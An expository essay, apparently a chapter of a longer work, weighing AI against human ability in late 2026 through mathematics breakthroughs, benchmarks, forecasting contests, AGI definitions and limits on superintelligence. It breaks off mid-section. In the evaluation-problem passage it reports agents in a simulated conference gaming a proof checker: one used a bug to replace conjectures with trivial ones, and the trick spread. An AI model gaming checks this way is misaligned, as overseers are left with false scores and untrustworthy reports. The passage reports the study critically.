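Months-long trials that compare machines with people doing the same job are expensive and rare, so most comparisons available in December 2026 cover shorter work with clear answers. The most convincing use open problems in mathematics, which avoid contamination from training data and have solutions that mathematicians can check.

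### Open problems in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled grid give somewhat more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. Specialists had failed to settle the conjecture for eighty years when an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The model proved that, for some δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

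Two months later AI helped to settle an older problem, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns rules that move points around in space, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones, meaning a sum of terms such as 3*x*²*y*. Some of these rules cannot be reversed. Squaring, for example, sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so the result does not reveal the starting point. The slope of *x*² is a sign of this, because it is zero at *x* = 0, where squaring folds the number line back on itself. A polynomial in one variable whose slope is the same non-zero number everywhere is a straight line, which is easy to reverse.

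In more dimensions, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. It measures how much the rule stretches a tiny volume around each point, and is negative if the rule also mirrors that volume. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses the first. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, which takes its title from the post that announced the answer, recounts that several mathematicians, two of them famous, published proofs that turned out to have subtle errors.

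Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on 20 July 2026. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the answer. The rule takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

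Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it doubles every tiny volume and reflects it. Yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can reverse it. The first of the three is easy to check, because almost every term is zero. For the second, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The new coordinates are

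1. −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An example this short is easy to verify but was very hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) points out that the determinant of such a rule could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must vanish. Three polynomials in three variables, of the same degree as the rule, have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, therefore thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find the example by brute force.

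The day after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They also obtained counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the rule leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open. Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation of why the example works.

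So people asked the question, checked the answer and explained it, and the model found the counterexample, which people had failed to do. Alpöge did not at first publish his prompts, so outsiders could not judge how much guidance the model had received. The counterexample was new, but the model may have taken some of the ideas behind it from unpublished work. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mathematician who found that an unfinished draft of related research had been publicly available online since January 2025, and who believes that AI models were trained on it.

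### The Riemann hypothesis

Dean and Naibo had expected AI to settle questions that a single finite object can answer, and the Jacobian counterexample is such an object. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, needed a proof that covers infinitely many cases. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a standard formula gives 37,607,950,281 primes up to a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error for this estimate is below about 1.1 million, and that the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*.

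Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (August 2026) that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written.

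A proof checker can confirm that the steps are valid, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) noted on the day of the release that experts still had to make sure the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) described four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the library's statement. Several independent programs checked the proof itself, and two of these programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

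People contributed more to this result than a single request. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He combined two ideas from a simpler setting and chose where to apply them. Claude then did much of the technical work, in a branch of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats a comparison from Quanta Magazine: the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt.

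Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Nobody could learn much from reading 17 million lines of code, which Alpöge himself admitted was full of rubbish (Le Fil IA, *« C’était une blague »*, 2026). On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that this version passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for humans with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

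Another famous problem besides the Riemann hypothesis was solved that autumn. Computational Complexity reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and had written its results out fully in Lean. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result.

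On these problems, machines working with people have exceeded what the best living mathematicians could do without machines. These successes do not show how often the machines fail, because failed attempts mostly go unreported. A benchmark records failures too, because the model has to attempt every problem. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level problems with definite answers. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives a score of 97.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

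The human baseline for FrontierMath is rough. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams four and a half hours to work on 23 easier problems from the benchmark. Each team had four or five people, most of them strong mathematics students or specialists. The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, and all the teams together solved 35 per cent. Specialists given weeks would do much better in their own fields, but no individual knows all the fields that the benchmark covers.

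### Software, science and professional work

It is often easy to check whether a program runs, but harder to tell whether other programmers will find its code acceptable. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in its comparison. That score alone does not show how the model compares with human programmers, because maintainers turn down many human contributions too. A fair comparison would need the acceptance rate for people who attempted the same changes.

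Many of the scores the AGI Society lists for Astra also lack human scores for comparison. They include 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. Students scored about 72 per cent on the original OSWorld in 2024, but they would not necessarily score the same on the new version.

Science has a better measure, at least for exam questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the relevant subject score about 70 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than that in 2024. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that specialists in more than a hundred subjects wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. Astra scored 57.2 per cent on it, with tools such as web search. No single person could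 answer most of the questions, so the models have much broader knowledge than any individual. But answering questions is only part of a scientist's work, and much of the rest takes place in a laboratory.

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people on professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 they judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good as the expert's in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. That result is a year old, and newer models are stronger. But each task came with full instructions and the necessary files, so the models did not have to work out what needed doing.

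### Where people still lead

Whole projects are harder for machines than separate tasks. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a client would accept in 2.5 per cent of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is no guide to their present level, but it can still be compared with the first GDPval results, published a month earlier. GDPval tested separate tasks, and the best model equalled or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons.

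Models do worse on projects than on tasks partly because longer work gives them more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and that its chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/8). For a forty-hour project, that is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The model is 90 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 73 minutes. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than this formula predicts. People make mistakes too, but colleagues usually catch some of them, and a fair comparison would give the machine the same help.

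People also get better at a job by doing it. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can keep what it learns at work only in its current context or its notes. Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes, even though those games are short. A new accountant spends months learning which clients pay late and which colleague to ask about tax. Better memory over a single game is weak evidence that a machine could do the same.

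People also learn from much less data than machines do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the model learned many languages and subjects, and children also learn by seeing and touching things. Once trained, a model can pick up a new task quickly, as Astra did in the ARC games, so people's clearest lead is in how little data they need to become competent in the first place. That lead matters most in work that little has been written about.

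The gap between machines and people is easiest to see in physical work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which most adults could do. Astra could not attempt this without a robot body. Machines do better in some physical work, such as driving. Waymo's researchers compared the record of its driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas, and found that the taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Waymo's cars drive in a limited number of cities, whereas a coffee-making robot would have to work in kitchens it had never seen. A lack of hands matters to a claim about intellectual performance mainly where the thinking depends on handling things, as it does in surgery and experimental science.

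The ability to choose worthwhile questions is harder to measure. Mathew suggested the Jacobian problem, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first remark may be true of his own work, but it is not true of AI systems in general, since no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His second is harder to dismiss, because people had chosen all the famous targets long before, and a system that proves other people's conjectures has not shown that it can think of good ones.

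In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy used to work well because mathematicians could hardly prove a deep theorem without learning why it was true. Two months after the paper, the Riemann proof broke this link between proving and understanding. The medalists' objection is mostly about the purpose of mathematics, and it does not imply that machines are bad at explaining. Claude helped cut the proof to a two-hundredth of its length within a week, and if models can also make it intelligible, people's lead in explaining proofs will be small.

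### Has AI reached the human level?

Nine months before the Riemann proof appeared, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment article that AI had reached the human level and that language models are a form of AGI by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They define general intelligence as ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. According to Johnson's summary for the university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these.

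Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is the level of the Turing test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second tier is the expert level, which includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary discoveries. In February, Chen and colleagues credited the leading models with the first two tiers. The autumn's mathematical results are evidence for the third, but they cover only one field, and an expert guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

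They answer the complaint that models state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. Errors alone therefore cannot disqualify a machine, but their number and predictability still matter to an employer. They answer the objection that machines lack bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example works well for physics, but poorly if intelligent work also includes nursing, which requires a body.

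In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between human and machine intelligence. He argues that people are the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, and that nobody fully understands how their minds work. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, which in his view is enough to explain their behaviour without any intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully explain what the system does.

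No machine could meet that condition, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. If premise 1 is true, a complete neuroscience would also disqualify people. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also much less than knowing how it works. Nobody could have inferred from the principle of token prediction that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two separate paths. Vannacci's real concern is whether understanding lies behind the behaviour, which is a different question from how well the machine performs.

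The claims grew bolder after OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Both men's companies profit from the belief. The AGI Society, whose members study AGI, noted that neither man had defined AGI or proposed a test for it, and compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. It found evidence on several of them, but for others, including the Turing test, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the relevant abilities. The Society also noted that a stronger internal model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is evidence about what AI can do but not about Astra.

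The proposed tests hold machines to different human standards. Most adults would pass Wozniak's coffee test. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed ten tasks, of which a machine should complete at least eight. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel, and hardly any people would pass. A machine could easily fail the coffee test and do well on the ten tasks.

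Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that for this reason a bare claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false. The claim gets a meaning only when someone specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. One of his measures of generality is the average

*G* = E[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

where Π is the score of system *A* on a task τ, with resources *B*, and the average is over tasks drawn in the specified proportions. Suppose a machine scores 0.95 on written assignments and 0.40 on learning an unfamiliar job, and a person scores 0.80 on both. If nine tasks in ten are written assignments, the machine averages 0.895 and is ahead. If half of them are, it averages 0.675 and is behind. The two sides could agree about every score and still disagree about whether the machine had reached the human level.

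Majumdar's other measure is the score a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. In the first mixture, the machine was ahead on average, but the score it reaches on at least 95 per cent of tasks is only 0.40, against the person's 0.80. Someone who wants help with reports will care about the average, but the second measure matters more if the machine will be left in charge.

Much of the public argument is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate, so in his view AGI arrived years ago. Others now use "AGI" to mean what used to be called superintelligence. Neither side would change its mind if Astra's scores were ten points higher or lower.

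Other disagreements are about facts, and these concern the abilities in which people appear to lead. Nobody can tell from a definition whether a machine left alone for six months would learn a job, or whether it can find a question that mathematicians will think worth asking. Chen and colleagues are right if the standard is an average adult doing written work, and the models also equal experts on many such tasks. If Huang's statement means that a machine can take over any intellectual job, it goes well beyond the results the AGI Society collected. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested a direct way to test such a claim, which was to measure what share of people's paid jobs a machine could do acceptably.

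## Why machines could go beyond the human level, and what limits them

A machine could do every paid job acceptably without doing any of them better than the people it replaced. Whether machines can exceed people depends on premise 4, that nothing fixes the human level as the upper limit. This premise already holds for chess, Go and parts of mathematics, where machines have passed the best people. It is less clear how widely it holds, and how far machines could surpass people before something else, such as a shortage of information, limited them.

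### Methods that keep working past the human level

Chalmers argues that whoever builds a human-level machine will soon build a better one, because the method will probably be extendible, meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Developers who reach the human level by training, for example, could train for longer or improve the learning algorithm. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent, but Chalmers expects it to lead to an extendible method, because researchers could run the copies faster and learn from them how thinking works.

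The conclusion follows almost directly from his definition, so the argument depends on whether training is extendible beyond the human level. It was in board games, where AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours. Pretraining a language model, by contrast, rewards it for predicting what people write, not for improving on it. Reinforcement learning removes that limit wherever a program can score the answers, as in mathematics, but much intellectual work cannot be scored this way.

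An opponent of premise 4 can reply that people are already at or near the limit of what is possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached such a limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre has neither constraint. People might instead be at a local peak, where small changes bring no improvement even though better designs exist. Chalmers answers that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many paths to improvement, and that designers can also jump to a very different design. Engineers did something like this when they replaced hand-written rules with trained networks.

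### Speed, memory and copies

A large language model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute, thirty times the speed of ordinary speech. The differences in hardware speed are much larger. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million, more than a million times faster. A neuron fires at most several hundred times a second, while a chip performs a couple of billion cycles. Comparing outputs is more useful, because the hardware ratios greatly exaggerate the difference in speed of thought. The brain's neurons all work at once, and a large language model needs billions of operations for each token.

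Some language models can also hold far more in short-term memory than people can. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four unrelated items in mind at once. Some language models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. However, they do not use every part of a text that long equally well.

The ability to copy machines may matter even more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in 40 seconds, while training another surgeon takes more than a decade. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June, that a copy can include everything the original has experienced as well as its program. Copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights.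 People mostly have to use language, and speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. The same connection carries about ten billion times as much, though a bit of a weight update usually conveys far less than a bit of speech.

These advantages may have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep and general ideas because they can exchange so little information. A machine without that limit might not need such ideas, and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a recording of someone else's actions is not always enough for learning how to act, so machines may learn less from pooled experience than it seems.

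Suppose a machine does a research engineer's job exactly as well as a competent human, but ten times as fast. If the human works 2,000 hours a year and the machine runs for all 8,760, the machine does 87,600 hours of human work a year, or nearly 44 working years. A thousand copies would do about 44,000 working years in one calendar year, equal to about 1,100 forty-year careers, though by Chalmers's standard none of the copies would be more intelligent than the engineer.

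Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts put in 100,000 working years over ten years, so about 2,300 copies of the engineer could match those hours in one year.

More hours of work do not always produce better results, however. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. Extra copies of a machine help most with work that can be divided into parts, such as testing thousands of possible designs, and least with problems where one person's insight is better than any number of ordinary attempts.

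### A scale with a top

Comparing machines far above the human level requires a measure that does not use people as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*

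Here π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where total reward is capped at 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), so simpler environments count more. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

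For example, environments with complexities of 10 and 12 bits have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. A specialist that earns the full reward in the second and nothing in the first adds 1/4,096 to its score, while a generalist that earns half the reward in both adds 2.5/4,096. Deep Blue gets a very low score despite its skill at chess, because it would fail in almost every other environment.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it then gives 58, which would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to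 Occam's razor. Test-writers choose simple patterns on purpose, but a hospital or an economy may not follow one.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, and revises the weights as observations come in. Before each action it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because nobody can compute *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment would require knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Even with *K*, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

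Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so any practical test has to approximate it. Some programs also approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. AIXI is therefore the top of the scale, but engineers could not use it as a design.

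Legg and Hutter's formula gives a coherent version of superintelligence, and its maximum doesn't depend on human ability. This answers a complaint in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But the formula averages over every world a computer could simulate, including countless ones that nobody cares about, so a higher score does not guarantee better legal advice. It also cannot be used to measure how far people are below the maximum.

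### Four routes and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe four routes from human-level machines to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The first is to scale up current methods with larger models, more data and more computation. The second is to develop a new kind of design. The third is to organise many human-level machines into groups that achieve more than any member could, as companies do with people. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research.

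The first route is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective computation by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, so it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. If spending stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. These figures are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could interrupt the trends.

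| Bottleneck | How it could slow or stop progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material for training | Simulations, data that models generate, methods that learn from less |
| Money and resources | Spending on chips and energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| The neural-network approach | Large trained networks turn out not to be enough | New designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
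| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy discoveries | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human ideas cannot form new ones | Learning from the physical world, or working in groups |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score general ability above the human level | Tests that AI writes, open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
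| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on development | Economic and military competition |

Most of these limits could stop progress at any level, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped it exactly at the human level. The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem are exceptions, because both arise from machines' dependence on people.

Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, proposed an "abstraction barrier", arguing that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts. For example, according to the report, a language model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity. That is probably right, but people who started with the same knowledge needed more than two centuries and a great many new measurements to get there. AlphaZero learned to judge positions without human examples, though within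 a game whose rules people had fixed. The conjecture is reasonable for systems that learn only from text, but weaker for systems that can experiment.

The evaluation problem has already appeared in practice. Genewein and colleagues recount a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. Training on the resulting scores would have made the agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics. This kind of mistake gets harder to notice as machines move beyond what people can check.

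The most dramatic forecasts depend on recursive improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

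According to Chalmers, the most important assumption here is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10 per cent better than the one before, the 25th would be almost eleven times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains shrank from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, capability would level off only about 21 per cent above where it began.

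Premise 4 does not depend on which of these is right. Machines that ended 21 per cent above the best people would still be above them, and human engineers can build better machines without an intelligence explosion, as they did with AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player without designing a successor.

### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

People can already achieve the best possible result on some tasks. Two good players of noughts and crosses always draw, and no machine can do better against perfect play. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. A child can learn this, and a superintelligence that couldn't observe or influence the toss would do no better.

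Chaotic systems impose a related limit. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately would then extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days, and measuring them a million times as accurately would extend it by only forty days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow much faster, so the gains are smaller. A better forecaster can make fuller use of the measurements but cannot recover details that nobody measured.

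Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. A drug project might need five years of thinking and five years of watching patients. The machine that does 44 working years in a year would finish the thinking in about six weeks, but the project would still take just over five years instead of ten. Extra copies of the machine would barely help unless they found a way to replace the trial with a simulation or to learn the answer from a shorter trial. Genewein and colleagues expect the same delay to slow recursive improvement, since somebody has to build and test each new generation of chips.

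Missing data can leave a question open even when there is plenty of time to think. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, loses touch with 200, and finds that 600 of the rest recovered. The overall recovery rate is between 60 per cent, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 80 per cent, if all of them did. The simplest assumption is that they did as well as the rest, which gives 75 per cent, but this is badly wrong if they disappeared because they were too ill to return. A clever analyst can work out whom to telephone and may find useful clues in other records, but cannot narrow the range without new information or an assumption that might be false.

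In general, none of these limits is at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that the known limits of physics, logic and computation are rarely enough to determine whether a particular achievement is possible. For example, no foreseeable machine could play provably perfect chess, but machines play far better than people.

### Is there room above expert forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important real-world tasks involve so much chance that trained people are already near the best achievable result. They consider chess unusual because human players fall far short of what is possible. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes their testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their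 own interests.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event has a probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

When *p* is 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and expects a score of 0.16. Someone who says 0.7 expects 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 0.16 irreducible, and it is sixteen times the 0.01 penalty for a fairly poor estimate. But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. A machine that found a telling detail in ten thousand local news reports might correctly move from 0.8 to 0.95, and its expected score would fall to about 0.05. So how much better than people machines could forecast has to be measured.

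The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots finished 20.03 points a question behind the professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026, too small to show that the professionals were better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a gap of 0.26, well within the range of chance, though four of the professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals.

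ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, while the best AI scored 0.059 (lower is better). By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

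Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the outcome, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests avoid the problem because people and bots answer the same new questions.

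Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different weakness. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. None of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, demonstrably beat that price after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Parity between them on these questions may show only that both stayed near a price neither could improve on. It may also mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, that there was little room to improve on it.

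Other observers think machines are moving ahead. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup. A year earlier he had denied that language models could compete with the best people, though he now works with a company that makes one of the agents. In November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on conventional forecasting questions. Researchers still need to find out how well it handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

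*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The contests do not test persuasion, and their results do not go that far for forecasting. The best bots have caught up with a team of professionals but not clearly passed it, so the forecasting prediction has not yet been falsified. It looks much less safe than it did in 2025, because the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year. If they level off here, the cause could be a ceiling just above human skill, or they could be pausing briefly before they pass humans. A few more seasons should help to show which is the case.

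## Seventy years of predictions, hopeful and sceptical

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasters is one of many made since 1950 about what machines would do by a certain date, or would never do. Enough of those dates have passed to check many of the claims.

### Hopeful dates

The early optimists were mostly people who built AI programs. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the three creators of the Logic Theorist, made four predictions in a banquet speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many other AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to see whether AI deserved its reputation for hype.

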